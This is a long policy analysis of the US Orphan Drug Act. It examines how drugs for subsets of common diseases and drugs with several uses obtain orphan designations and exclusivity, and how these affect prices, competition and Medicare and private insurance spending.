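The FDA took a step in this direction in 2017, when it granted larotrectinib and entrectinib its first orphan designations that did not depend on where in the body a tumour had started. Both drugs target tumours in which part of one of the NTRK genes has fused with another gene. Defining a disease by a shared genetic change pools small groups of patients from many cancers instead of dividing them.

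#### Prices and revenue

For cancer drugs approved in the same period, Kesselheim and colleagues compared monthly prices in 2014 dollars.

| Type of cancer drug | Number of drugs | Median monthly price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan, for a biomarker subset | 10 | $9,897 | $6,170 to $13,672 |
| Other orphan | 8 | $12,764 | $9,240 to $64,260 |
| Non-orphan | 19 | $8,701 | $5,535 to $77,554 |

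The median price of the biomarker drugs was 14% higher than that of non-orphan drugs and 22% lower than that of other orphan drugs. With so few drugs and such wide ranges, these differences could easily be due to chance. The prices also exclude confidential rebates to insurers. The authors conclude that prices did not differ substantially, and that companies charge what they can, regardless of what a drug cost to develop.

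This does not show that the biomarker drugs would have been profitable without the Act. At about the same monthly price, a drug with few patients earns less than one with many, unless its patients take it for much longer. Eight of the 13 drugs had American sales figures for 2014. Crizotinib earned $438 million and ivacaftor $463 million, but the other six earned between $23 million and $88 million each. Some of these six were new and may have earned much more later. A proper test would compare each drug's expected revenue with its development cost, but the study had no cost data.

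Herder takes the study as a sign that the 2013 rule, or the way the FDA applies it, may be inadequate. The study is weak evidence for this because companies have to request designation before they apply for approval, so most of the 13 drugs probably obtained it under the old wording. More importantly, a stricter version of the same test would not exclude a drug that really suits only patients with one mutation. To exclude it, the FDA would need a different test, based on money or on a broader count of patients.

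### The FDA's own counts

Orphan designations rose from an average of 63 a year between 1984 and 2003 to 353 in 2015, and biomarker drugs were an obvious possible cause. Pink Sheet's *Targeted Therapies On FDA’s Orphan Designation Radar* (2013) reported that the FDA was watching for a rise in designations for a "smaller slice" of a common disease.

FDA staff later examined why drugs had received orphan designation. In *Precision Medicines' Impact on Orphan Drug Designation* (2019), they concluded that biomarker drugs for parts of common diseases had not driven the increase in orphan designations. Orphan subsets of every kind made up a relatively small proportion of the total.

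This is compatible with what Kesselheim and colleagues found. They counted approved drugs, while the FDA staff counted designations, most of which never lead to approval. And if only ten of the 84 approved orphan drugs came from subsets of common diseases, that is arguably a small proportion too.

The FDA's conclusion, however, covers only groups that the agency classed as orphan subsets. If the FDA accepts a narrow group as a distinct disease, as it does with pneumonia in cystic fibrosis, the designation does not count as a subset. Yin's figure of just under a quarter of designations up to 2003 is based on a broader definition, so comparing the two results does not show that splitting has declined.

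*Using four decades of FDA orphan drug designations to describe trends* (2021) reports that the FDA granted 5,099 orphan designations from 1983 to 2019. Cancer's share rose from 24% (73 designations) in the 1980s to 39% (1,163) in the 2010s, which the study attributes mainly to advances in cancer science. Some of the new cancer designations must have been for biomarker subsets, but many cancers are rare in their own right, and the study does not count the two groups separately.

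### Children with common diseases

For many years, the FDA's test had an exception for children. If fewer than 200,000 children had a disease that was common in adults, a company could obtain orphan designation for a drug's use in children without showing that the drug was inappropriate for adults. The FDA hoped this would encourage companies to develop drugs for children.

The exception created a loophole in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, which generally requires a company seeking approval for a new drug to study it in children as well as adults if children also get the disease. The law exempted drugs with orphan designation. A company developing a drug for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease that mostly affects adults, could obtain orphan designation for children with the disease. It could then apply for approval in adults and use the children's designation to avoid studying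 the drug in children.

A company that did this would not have collected the tax credit for paediatric trials, since it would not have run any. Instead, it gained by using a designation meant to encourage paediatric research to avoid the cost of running trials in children.

The FDA proposed to end the exception in draft guidance in December 2017 and finalized the guidance in 2018. Pink Sheet's *Disease 'Subsetting' Not Driving Jump In Orphan Designations, US FDA Says* lists related coverage that describes the proposal as closing a loophole. A company seeking designation for children with a common disease now has to show either that the children have a distinct disease or that some property of the drug makes it inappropriate for adults.

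## How one drug collects many orphan designations

The FDA counts the patients with each disease separately, so a company whose drug may treat several rare diseases can request a designation for each one, regardless of the total number of patients. The company earns the tax credit on trials in each designated disease, and each approval can start its own seven years of exclusivity for the approved use.

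By 2017, at least six drugs had more than 200,000 patients across their approved orphan uses. They included Humira, which reduces inflammation, and the cancer drugs Avastin and Revlimid.

Three-quarters of the 432 orphan drugs that the FDA had approved by May 2017 had only one orphan approval, but best-selling drugs tend to have more. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *High-expenditure Medicare drugs often qualified for Orphan Drug Act incentives* (2021) examined 40 of the drugs on which Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, spent the most in 2018. Twenty-two had orphan status, and 16 of those had more than one designation. The blood-cancer drug Imbruvica had 13 designations, eight of which had led to an approval.

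A single designation can also lead to several periods of exclusivity. If the FDA approves a drug for some of the patients with a designated disease and later for others, each approval starts its own seven-year period. FDA Law Blog's *Orphan Drugs* (2017) lists dozens of examples from the FDA's orphan database. One is Velcade, which the FDA designated for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in January 2003. The agency approved it that May for patients who had already received two treatments, in 2005 for those who had received one, and in 2008 for those who had received none. The three periods ended in 2010, 2012 and 2015, so the designation produced 12 years of protection.

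### Common disease first: Humira

The FDA approved Humira (adalimumab) for rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease, on December 31, 2002. The drug was already on sale when the FDA gave it its first orphan designation, for the juvenile form of the disease, in March 2005. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Manipulate Orphan Drug Rules To Create Prized Monopolies* reports that the manufacturer, now AbbVie, had estimated that 30,000 to 50,000 Americans had the juvenile form. The FDA approved this use for children aged four and over in February 2008, and for younger children, from age two, in September 2014. Exclusivity ended in 2015 for the older group and in 2021 for the younger group.

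By the end of 2016, the FDA had also approved Humira for Crohn's disease in children, hidradenitis suppurativa (a painful, chronic skin disease) and uveitis (inflammation inside the eye). That made five orphan approvals from four designations. A sixth followed in September 2018, when the FDA extended the uveitis approval to children aged two and older (Optum, *Humira® (adalimumab)*, 2018).

These uses make up a small part of Humira's sales, which Center for Biosimilars' *AHIP Report Cites Reference Biologics as Examples of Orphan Drug Gaming* puts at $18.4 billion worldwide. Only 9% of Medicare patients' Humira in 2018 was for an orphan use. Medicare covers few children, so that figure leaves out most patients with two of the four diseases, but *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (Chandra 2021) also puts the orphan share of all Humira spending below 10%. KFF Health News calculated that a tenth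 of Humira's sales would still be worth more than $1 billion a year.

The skin disease is the clearest case where the tax credit could have paid for little of the research. The FDA was already reviewing AbbVie's application for approval when it granted the orphan designation in May 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Grants Orphan Designation To AbbVie’s Humira, Other Drugs* (2015). A company needs trial results to apply for approval, and the credit covers only what it spends after designation. AbbVie may have expected orphan status when it planned the trials, but by the time it got the designation, the main remaining reward was exclusivity. FDAnews' *AbbVie’s Humira for Chronic Skin Disease Gains Orphan Drug Status* noted at the time that Humira's US patent was due to expire in December 2016.

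Other best-sellers, including the cholesterol drug Crestor and the psychiatric drug Abilify, were also on the mass market before they won orphan approval. Avastin, which the FDA first approved in 2004 for colorectal cancer, had 11 approved orphan uses by late 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Government Investigation Finds Flaws In the FDA’s Orphan Drug Program*.

### Rare disease first: Botox and Rituxan

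Botox (botulinum toxin) started as an orphan drug. Alan Scott, the doctor who developed it, says in *Alan Scott, MD* that it was licensed on 29 December 1989. The licence covered blepharospasm (uncontrolled blinking) and strabismus (misaligned eyes) in patients aged 12 and over.

According to Allergan, which acquired the drug, 20,000 to 50,000 Americans have blepharospasm, but nearly 4% of adults, or millions of people, have strabismus. The licence referred to cases associated with dystonia, a disorder that makes muscles contract involuntarily, and the FDA presumably counted only those.

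Doctors soon found other uses. Off-label use grew so quickly from 1992 to 1997 that Allergan temporarily ran out of the drug, according to The Hospitalist. In Yin's model, a company loses little by accepting a narrow label if doctors prescribe its drug widely anyway, and this seems to be true of Botox. The FDA approved it for cervical dystonia, which affects the neck, in December 2000 and for frown lines in April 2002, according to MMIT's *Drug Pipeline Review Botox onabotulinumtoxinA*. By its thirtieth anniversary, the drug had 11 medical uses, including chronic migraine and overactive bladder, according to CPHI Online's *Botox still looking good on 30th anniversary*. Only three of its approvals are orphan approvals.

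Rituxan (rituximab) also began as an orphan drug. The FDA first approved the antibody for lymphoma and later for rheumatoid arthritis. By March 2020, it had four orphan designations, three of which led to approvals. Medicare spent $1.7 billion on it in 2018, and 54% of the units went to patients with its orphan diseases. Of the 13 drugs in the Inspector General's sample with both orphan and common uses, Rituxan was the only one that Medicare patients took more often for rare diseases than for common ones.

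Kao-Ping Chua, a paediatrician and health services researcher, warns in the University of Michigan's *Most dollars spent on top-selling “orphan drugs” don’t go to treat people* that companies may seek a rare-disease approval first even if they suspect that a drug would work in a common disease. They can run smaller trials, set a high starting price and keep that price when the larger market opens. Tim Coté, who used to run the FDA's orphan office and now advises companies, said on a trade-news webcast that about half of orphan drugs are approved with a single pivotal trial. The FDA, citing a patient group's report, said two-thirds are approved with one such trial and supporting evidence from elsewhere. The agency usually asks for two or three pivotal trials for a mass-market drug.

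The histories of Botox and Rituxan are consistent with this strategy, but they do not show that either company followed it. A company might also start with a rare disease because the science is clearest there, and discover the larger market later.

### Three counts that seem to disagree

In January 2017, Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) reported that more than 70 orphan drugs were repurposed mass-market drugs and that more than 80 others had several orphan approvals. It said these drugs accounted for about a third of orphan approvals since 1983, but the figure appears to be a share of drugs, since companies had brought almost 450 orphan drugs to market by then.

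*How Orphan Drugs Win The 'Monopoly' Game* classed a drug as mass-market first if the FDA had approved it for anything before its first orphan approval. The reporters did not try to count drugs that moved from a rare disease to a common one, because the data were too inconsistent. Botox was therefore included in their total only because it had several orphan approvals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the programme after three senators read press reports like these. It found that 38.5% of orphan approvals from 2008 to 2017 were for new uses of drugs the FDA had already approved. As Chandra notes, the earlier approval could have been for a rare disease or a common one. GAO counted approvals, not drugs, so a drug with six orphan uses could appear six times. The 351 approvals of that decade went to 252 drugs, according to Center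 for Biosimilars' *GAO Finds Trouble With Orphan Drug Designations*.

Mike Lanthier, an FDA analyst, responded to critics of the Orphan Drug Act at a rare-disease conference in October 2017. He examined all 451 orphan drugs approved from 1983 to 2016 and found that the FDA had first approved 83% of them for an orphan use and 12% for a common disease (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Analyst Counters Critiques of Orphan Drug Act*).

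| Count | Period | Unit | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF Health News | 1983 to about 2016 | Drugs, apparently | Drugs with an earlier mass-market approval, plus drugs with several orphan approvals | About a third |
| GAO | 2008 to 2017 | Approvals | New uses of drugs already approved for any disease, rare or common | 38.5% |
| Lanthier | 1983 to 2016 | Drugs | Drugs first approved for an orphan use | 83% |
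| Lanthier | 1983 to 2016 | Drugs | Drugs first approved for a common disease | 12% |

Lanthier's figures are compatible with the journalists'. The 83% includes drugs that began with one rare disease and later added more, which KFF Health News counted in its third. About a quarter of Lanthier's orphan-first drugs, or 21% of all orphan drugs, later gained another use. Another 17% did not start as orphan drugs. Together these groups make up 38% of orphan drugs, slightly more than the journalists found. Most of the disagreement is about whether a second approval for a rare-disease drug is a problem.

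About 5% of drugs fall outside Lanthier's categories. The FDA may have approved some of them for a rare and a common condition at the same time. On a single day in 2015, it approved Amgen's cholesterol drug Repatha to treat both an inherited disorder that affects about 300 Americans and high cholesterol in a group of up to 11 million people.

Lanthier also checked whether companies were using a rare disease "to get their foot in the door". Only 7% of the orphan-first drugs, or about 26, later gained approval for a common disease. Another 8% gained approval for other rare diseases, and 11% for further uses within the same disease.

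This is good evidence that the typical orphan drug stays an orphan drug. But many of these drugs had launched only recently, and some will have gained further uses since. A few drugs can also account for a lot of money. Three of the 20 best-selling drugs of 2016 had begun as orphan drugs before expanding into common diseases, and eight of the 20 had at least one orphan use.

### How much of the spending goes to rare diseases

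Chua, Kimmel and Conti (2021) used insurance claims data covering 12.8 million privately insured Americans under 65 to estimate how much of the spending on each of 15 top-selling partial orphan drugs was for its orphan uses. AJMC's *Spending on Orphan Drugs for Common Diseases Not Rare at All* reports that 21% of spending in 2018 went to rare diseases and more than 70% to common ones. The researchers could not assign nearly 8% to either category, which suggests off-label use.

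Eight of the drugs were first approved for a rare disease, and about 40% of the spending on them was still for common diseases. The other seven, including Humira, were first approved for a common disease, and only one dollar in 12 spent on them was for a rare one. Since rare diseases made up only 21% of spending overall, those seven drugs must have accounted for most of the money, and the 21% mainly reflects drugs like Humira.

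The sample leaves out people on Medicare, who are older and more likely to have cancer, so the shares could differ in the whole population. It also consists of best-sellers, the drugs most likely to be widely used for a common disease. FDA officials made the same objection to the Inspector General's sample.

A low share is also expected when a drug treats one disease with 30,000 patients and another with millions. It shows that the company had a large market without the orphan use, but not whether the company would have run the rare-disease trial without the reward or how much the reward was worth.

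### Whether stacked exclusivity keeps competitors out

Critics argue that companies "stack" orphan approvals so that one period of exclusivity follows another. Their usual example is Carnitor, Sigma-Tau's drug for a metabolic disorder. Its second orphan approval came four months before the first exclusivity period ended, and its third came in December 1999, one day before the second ended. Carnitor had some form of orphan exclusivity for more than 20 years. Sigma-Tau told KFF Health News that the timing reflected how long large trials take.

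However, each exclusivity period protects only one use. If a drug's exclusivity for disease A has ended but its exclusivity for disease B has five years left, the FDA can approve a generic version whose label mentions only disease A. Doctors may still prescribe that generic off-label for B. Lawyers call the omission of B from the label a carve-out. In *Sigma-Tau v. Schwetz* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the practice and ruled against Sigma-Tau, the company behind the best-known case of stacking.

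Companies have used this route for important drugs, including Gleevec. All but one of its orphan exclusivity periods had expired by 2015, and two generics entered the market even though the last period, for one group of leukaemia patients, ran until 2020.

The same is true of biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made in living cells. AbbVie told Axios that biosimilars of Humira would arrive two years before its last orphan exclusivity expired (*Blockbuster drugs are stacking up orphan approvals*). They arrived in 2023, according to BioWorld's *Humira*. Humira had been on sale for 20 years by then, but its many patents are a more likely reason for the delay than its orphan uses.

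Broader studies also suggest that orphan exclusivity usually adds little protection. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a review, cites an estimate that exclusivity protected new orphan drugs for an extra 0.8 to 0.9 years. A later study of 160 drugs, which excluded biologics such as Humira, found that exclusivity outlasted the patents for only a third of the drugs.

#### When a carve-out may fail

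FDA Law Blog identifies one situation in which stacking could work, which is when later approvals for the same disease replace the earlier wording on the label. By 2013, Velcade's exclusivity had expired for myeloma patients who had already had another treatment, but not for new patients. A generic company could in principle have sold a version for the first group. But if Velcade's label by then said only "multiple myeloma", it had no separate wording for each group, so the company could not have deleted the protected use and kept the other. The blog lists Velcade, Imbruvica and Avastin as possible examples. It suggests the FDA could let generic companies add limiting words to their labels.

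A pharmacy or hospital might also avoid stocking a generic if an insurer could refuse to pay for it when a patient has the protected disease. The evidence that pharmacies do this is anecdotal. Stacie Dusetzina, a health policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told Axios that orphan approvals might make competitors less likely to enter the market. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, replied that insurers are supposed to negotiate over this.

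#### The $591 billion estimate

A study of the FDA's orphan database up to May 2017 found that a second orphan approval was associated with an average of 4.7 more years of exclusivity. Drugs with five approvals had 13.4 years on top of the original seven. The study estimated that a lack of competition for 12 of these drugs could have cost the United States $591 billion, with a range of $393 billion to $790 billion.

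The dates behind the extra years are real, but competitors were not shut out of the whole market during those years. The economists' list of drugs with two decades or more of exclusivity includes Humira, which reaches that length only if the count starts in 2002, five years before it had any orphan exclusivity.

The cost estimate depends on even stronger assumptions. The economists multiplied the price of each drug by the number of Americans with the disease, although many patients never take the drug. They also assumed that competitors would have arrived after seven years and cut prices by about 20% for biologic drugs and 75% for others, but patents would have kept many of those competitors out anyway. For comparison, Medicare spent $31.5 billion in 2018 on all uses of the 22 orphan drugs in the Inspector General's sample. The economists acknowledged several of these limits, and I would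 not use the $591 billion figure to estimate what stacking has cost.

Companies may still value another period of exclusivity, because it protects sales for that use and gives competitors another obstacle. But serial designation probably delays competition much less than the long lists of exclusivity dates suggest.

### The case for rewarding further uses

Without these incentives, a doctor could still prescribe Humira off-label to a child with uveitis. But the doctor would have less evidence about the right dose and the risks, and the child's insurer could more easily refuse to pay. A trial followed by an approval helps with both problems. According to GAO's *Orphan Drugs* (2018), many patient groups said that companies would not study their drugs in rare diseases without the incentives.

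The FDA has encouraged the practice for the same reason. Gayatri Rao, who ran its orphan office in 2017, told KFF Health News that the agency had always allowed a "second bite of the apple, third bite of the apple" to promote repurposing. But she was surprised by how common it was and ordered a review of the designations from 2010 and 2015.

A company that already sells a drug may have little to gain from testing it in a rare disease. There are few new patients, and some are probably already taking the drug off-label. If the drug's patents are about to expire, a generic manufacturer may capture most of the new sales. In that situation, whether the company runs the trial could easily depend on the reward.

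Still, these trials are cheaper than developing a new drug, because the company already knows a good deal about the existing drug's safety. KFF Health News reported that Coté promoted this advantage in a video, telling companies they only had to show that the drug worked in the new disease. Chua doubts that a repurposed drug should earn the same benefits as one that would not exist without those benefits, and Gottlieb made a similar point about drugs already on the market.

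Both arguments can be right, but for different drugs. A company developing an ageing drug for a disease with a few hundred patients may need the full reward. AbbVie probably needed much less, since its drug's orphan uses may have brought in more than $1 billion a year. The FDA doesn't ask either company about expected sales, and the law offers both the same tax credit rate and seven years of market exclusivity.

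## Orphan drug prices and who pays them

The Orphan Drug Act sets no limit on what a company may charge for an orphan drug. *Disentangling the Cost of Orphan Drugs Marketed in the United States* (Althobaiti, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) compared the launch prices of 242 drugs that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2021. The median price for a year of treatment, or a full course if that was shorter, was $218,872 for orphan drugs and $12,798 for non-orphan drugs.

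More than half of new approvals are now for orphan drugs, so they have a large effect on the average price of all new drugs. According to Reuters' *US prices for new drugs fell in 2025* (2026), the median annual list price fell from more than $370,000 for drugs approved in 2024 to $216,000 for those approved in 2025. Pricing experts attributed the fall to a different mix of drugs, not to a change in how companies set prices.

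### Why insurers pay

An insurer usually gets a discount by threatening to steer patients to a rival drug. Many rare diseases have only one treatment, so the insurer cannot make that threat, and if it refuses to pay, a seriously ill patient may go untreated. The insurer also has few such patients, so paying for their treatment adds little to each customer's premium.

*Variation in US Private Health Plans' Coverage of Orphan Drugs* (Chambers et al., 2019) examined 5,000 coverage decisions by 17 large private insurers. The insurers covered orphan drugs without restrictions in 70% of decisions and refused coverage in 1%. For other specialty drugs, the figures were 53% and 6%. Insurers were more likely to restrict an orphan drug if it had an alternative, if it was among the most expensive, or if it treated one of the less rare diseases.

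Patents and orphan exclusivity also keep cheaper copies off the market, at least for a time.

The need to recover a fixed development cost from few patients can explain why a company won't invest unless it expects a high price, but not why insurers agree to pay that price. Orphan drugs may also cost less to develop than other drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites an estimate that their clinical development costs 29% less because their trials are smaller and succeed more often, although studies disagree about the success rates.

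Belgian data in *Pricing and reimbursement of orphan drugs* show how far prices make up for small patient numbers. If y is a drug's annual cost per patient and x is how common the disease is, the best fit is roughly

y = 26,230 × x^(−0.53).

With an exponent of −0.53, a disease with half as many patients has drugs that cost about 45% more, and total revenue is about 28% lower. If companies earned the same revenue from every disease, the exponent would be −1 and the drugs would cost twice as much. The number of patients explains less than half of the variation in cost.

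### One price for every use

American insurers have traditionally paid for drugs by the dose, so a drug has the same price whatever doctors prescribe it for (ICER, 2016). The strategy Chua warned about can work because a high price set for a rare disease still applies after the FDA approves the drug for a common one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug could treat 10,000 people with a rare disease and 200,000 with a common one. Insurers would pay $100,000 a year for each rare-disease patient. The common disease has other treatments, so insurers would cover all of its patients only if the drug cost $10,000 a year. At $100,000, they would cover only the 15% for whom the other treatments had failed.

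| How the company sets the price | Rare-disease revenue | Common-disease revenue | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for everyone | $0.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| A separate price for each disease | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $100,000 for everyone | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

The company earns most by charging the high price for both diseases, even though it loses 170,000 patients. This earns more than charging separate prices whenever the share of common-disease patients who still get the drug is larger than the low price divided by the high price, which here is 10%. If the company must charge one price for both diseases, the high price earns more than the low one as long as that share is above 5.5%.

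The order of approvals matters because companies can keep a high price more easily than they can raise a low one. IQVIA's *One Product, Different Indications, Different Prices* warns drug companies that launching for a large use first could limit what they can charge for later uses. A company would therefore have some reason to start with a rare disease even without the Act, which adds a tax credit and exclusivity. Geoffrey Joyce, a health economist at the University of Southern California, told Reuters that companies with widely useful drugs have "gamed" the incentives in this way.

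The law does not require a company to charge a single price for all of a drug's uses. According to *Feasibility of Indication-Specific Pricing for Life Cycle Management*, a company can sometimes charge different prices by selling a new formulation, using a different delivery device or obtaining a separate billing code.

#### How much carry-over costs

Cancer drugs provide most of the evidence, because many of them have several uses. Michaeli and Michaeli studied 145 of these drugs in *Cancer Drug Prices in the United States* and found that prices tended to be lower when the first approved use was for a more common cancer. For cancers added in later approvals, prices had little relation to how common the cancer was or how well the drug worked against it.

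Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent $28.2 billion on 123 cancer drugs in 2020. *Value-Based Indication-Specific Pricing and Weighted-Average Pricing* (Michaeli and Michaeli, 2024) estimates that a separate price for each use of a drug would have saved them about $3.0 billion, or 10.6%.

This is a rough estimate of what carry-over costs. The researchers predicted the separate prices from a statistical model that explained only 38% of the variation in first-use prices, and assumed doctors would prescribe the same amount at any price. Other economists expect separate prices to increase total spending, because companies would charge more to the patients who benefit most. The estimate also covers all cancer drugs, including those that never had orphan status.

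Partial orphan drugs cost insurers a lot in total. *Partial Orphan Cancer Drugs* (2024) puts Medicare and Medicaid spending at $570 million per partial orphan drug, compared with $305 million per non-orphan drug and $156 million per drug with only orphan uses. But partial orphan drugs also had the most patients, at 8,790 per drug, compared with 4,390 for non-orphan drugs and 1,730 for drugs with only orphan uses. Dividing spending by patients gives about $65,000 per patient for partial orphan drugs, $69,000 for non-orphan drugs and $90,000 for drugs with only orphan uses.

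By this measure, partial orphan drugs cost more in total because more people take them, not because they cost more per patient. Some may still have kept a high price first set for a rare disease, since the group combines drugs that started out treating rare diseases with drugs that started out treating common ones.

### Best-selling drugs for rare diseases only

A drug can also earn a great deal without any common use. *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (Mooney, Kesselheim and Rome, 2025) covers the 100 drugs with the highest American sales, after discounts, in 2022. Nineteen were approved only for rare diseases, nine for a single use and ten for several. Another 24 had both orphan and common uses.

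The 19 drugs had median sales of $1.97 billion and a median of about 17,000 patients. Dividing median sales by median patients gives roughly $115,000 per patient, although the two medians may come from different drugs. The patient numbers are estimates based on Medicare's average spending per person.

At least one of the 19 drugs treats a subset of a common disease. Osimertinib (Tagrisso) is for lung cancers with a mutation in the EGFR gene. The others include drugs for cystic fibrosis and for high blood pressure in the lungs, which are rare diseases in their own right.

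The top seller was the blood-cancer drug Revlimid, at $8.36 billion. The HHS Office of Inspector General had also singled it out in its review of 40 drugs with high Medicare spending. Seven of the 22 orphan drugs in that review were not approved for any common disease, and these generally cost the most per patient. The Inspector General attributed their revenue to high prices and to approvals for several rare diseases.

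Medicare's spending on Revlimid depended far more on the drug's price than on the number of diseases it treated. Revlimid had nine orphan approvals, but one disease, multiple myeloma, made up more than 90% of its orphan use in Medicare. In 2018, Medicare spent $3.7 billion on Revlimid for about 35,000 myeloma patients, or about $106,000 per patient.

The review also included the antibody sold as Prolia and Xgeva, which about 5,000 Medicare patients received for its orphan uses and more than 532,000 received for osteoporosis and other common conditions. The FDA objected that the review did not show what role orphan designation plays in pricing, "if it plays one at all". The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed that it had not studied how companies set prices.

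### The share of drug spending

Estimates of how much American drug spending goes to orphan drugs vary widely, mainly because some count only rare-disease uses and others count every sale of a drug with orphan status. Rare diseases accounted for 11% of spending at invoice prices in 2019, according to IQVIA figures published by NORD (2021), the rare-disease advocacy organisation. An earlier IQVIA series, cited by Chambers and colleagues, showed the share rising from 4% in 1997 to 10% in 2017.

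*Medicare Spending on Orphan Drugs With Single and Multiple Rare Disease Indications*, by Lyons, Min and colleagues, gives more recent Medicare figures. Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca or its rare-disease subsidiary, which have a direct interest in how Medicare treats these drugs.

| What the figure counts | Payer and year | Share of drug spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease uses of any drug | All US payers, 2019 | 11% |
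| The 19 best-sellers with only rare uses | All US payers, 2022 | 7.5% |
| All drugs with only rare uses | Medicare, 2022 | 12.9% |
| All orphan drugs, including their common uses | Medicare, 2022 | 32.4% |

The last figure is the largest because it includes all sales of drugs like Humira. Worldwide, orphan drugs' share of prescription sales has doubled since 2014 to almost a fifth, according to Citeline's *2026 Orphan Drugs Report* (2026). IQVIA's *US Medicine Use Climbs Amid Continued Affordability and Access Challenges* (2026) puts total US drug spending at $606 billion in 2025, so each percentage point of that spending is about $6 billion.

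Most of the money comes from taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums. Of the $45.1 billion spent on Mooney's 19 drugs, 52% was for Medicare patients, 8% for Medicaid patients and 40% for people with commercial insurance. Patients pay part of this themselves. For drugs that doctors administer, Medicare patients owe 20% of the cost, or $20,000 on a $100,000 drug, though most have extra insurance that covers some or all of their share.

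### Deflazacort and amifampridine

Critics of orphan drug prices often cite two drugs that patients could already get cheaply or free. Both treat diseases that are rare by any definition, so neither case involved splitting a common disease.

Deflazacort is a steroid that eases the symptoms of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Companies had sold it abroad for decades, and some American families imported it for $1,000 to $1,600 a year, usually without help from insurers, according to KFF Health News' *$89,000 Orphan Drug Gets A New Owner*. In February 2017, the FDA approved Marathon Pharmaceuticals' version, Emflaza, as an orphan drug. Marathon announced a list price of $89,000 a year and expected to receive $54,000 after discounts (Daily Herald's *An old drug gets a new price, $89,000 per year*).

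Members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Elijah Cummings accused Marathon of abusing the orphan drug programme. They pointed out that it had acquired the rights to old trial data and added new analyses, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA approves deflazacort for Duchenne muscular dystrophy but manufacturer delays launch*. Marathon replied that it had invested heavily, that no country had approved deflazacort for Duchenne before, and that few Americans were taking it. The company believed that only 7% to 9% of American patients received imported deflazacort (BioCentury's *Marathon, PTC deal*), which would be about 1,000 to 1,350 of the roughly 15,000 people with the disease.

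After the criticism, Marathon delayed the launch and sold the drug to PTC Therapeutics for $140 million plus a share of later sales. PTC set the price at $35,000 a year, after discounts, for a child weighing 25 kg, and promised that eligible patients would pay little or nothing (CureDuchenne's *EMFLAZA Launch Plan*). A family that had been paying $1,000 for imports might therefore have paid less, while its insurer paid far more.

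Emflaza's sales reached about $188 million in the first nine months of 2023. By early 2024, a pack of 30 tablets of 18 mg was listed at more than $9,706, according to AIS Health's *New FDA Approvals* (2024). A 20 kg child takes one such tablet a day, which costs about $118,000 a year before any discount.

The FDA approved the first generic version of Emflaza on 9 February 2024, exactly seven years after approving the original. Emflaza had no remaining patents by then, according to Fierce Pharma's *PTC's Emflaza to face generics this month after Aurobindo's final FDA nod*. Orphan exclusivity usually adds little to a drug's patent protection, but here it seems to have determined when competition began. The generic's label covered only patients aged five and over because Emflaza had separate exclusivity for younger children until June 2026.

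Amifampridine treats Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, an autoimmune disorder that weakens the muscles. Jacobus Pharmaceutical, a small family-owned company, had given away an equivalent drug for 20 years (Sherman, 2019, *This Once-Free Drug for a Rare Condition Now Costs $375,000*). It did so under an FDA programme that lets patients take experimental drugs outside trials. In November 2018, the FDA approved Catalyst Pharmaceuticals' version, Firdapse, and Catalyst set a list price of $375,000 a year. Catalyst told investors it expected to receive more than $300,000 after discounts (Lincoln Daily News, *Catalyst Pharma sees net price of drug, once free, topping $300,000*).

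Catalyst answered that only about 200 of some 3,000 American patients had received the free drug (BioSpace, *Catalyst Pharma Fires Back at Sen. Bernie Sanders’ Allegations*). It also argued that an experimental drug should not be the standard treatment (Brennan, 2019, *Catalyst Defends $375,000 Price Tag for Previously Free Drug*). Catalyst later sued the FDA over a rival version from Jacobus.

Both companies had a point about access, since insurers are more likely to pay for a drug once the FDA approves it, and more doctors know how to use it. But the value of exclusivity depends on the price the company can charge, not on what it spent. At $300,000 each, the 200 patients who used to get the drug free would alone bring Catalyst $60 million a year.

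### Orphan status or market power

A company that sells the only treatment for a serious disease can charge a high price whether or not the drug has orphan status. The Act helped give Emflaza's seller that power, but most new drugs already have patents. For those drugs, the question is whether orphan status affects the price at all.

The 17-fold price gap that Althobaiti and colleagues found is a poor guide to the effect of orphan status, because orphan drugs differ from other drugs in many ways. After they adjusted for features such as whether a drug treated cancer, whether it was a biologic and how long patients took it, orphan drugs cost 2.8 times as much as other drugs. They did not adjust for the number of patients, so even this smaller gap could be due to how rare the diseases are.

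Competition affects prices even among orphan drugs. *2015-2024 Pricing Advantage of First-in-Indication Non-Oncology Orphan Products Versus Late Entrants* covers 108 orphan drugs for diseases other than cancer. The first drug for a disease cost about $254,000 more at launch than drugs that already had a competitor. Excluding drugs for diseases with fewer than 1,000 American patients reduced the gap to about $83,000, so much of it came from the rarest diseases.

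Cancer drugs are generally expensive, so the best way to isolate the effect of orphan status on price is to compare cancer drugs with each other. *FDA approval, clinical trial evidence, efficacy, epidemiology, and price* (2023) does this for 147 drugs that were still on patent.

| Approved cancer use | Monthly price in 2023 | Compared with non-orphan uses |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan, fewer than 6,600 Americans affected | $70,128 | 4.8 times |
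| Orphan, 6,600 to 200,000 affected | $33,313 | 2.3 times |
| Orphan, within a cancer affecting more than 200,000 | $16,484 | 1.1 times |
| Non-orphan | $14,508 | 1.0 |

All three orphan groups qualify for the same incentives, yet prices in the rarest cancers are more than four times those for orphan uses within common cancers. Orphan uses within common cancers cost only 14% more than non-orphan uses, the same gap that Kesselheim and colleagues found for biomarker drugs in a much smaller sample. Rarity therefore seems to affect price much more than orphan status does. The true effect of orphan status could be somewhat larger than 14%, because a drug with both orphan and non-orphan uses has one price, which narrows the gap between the two averages.

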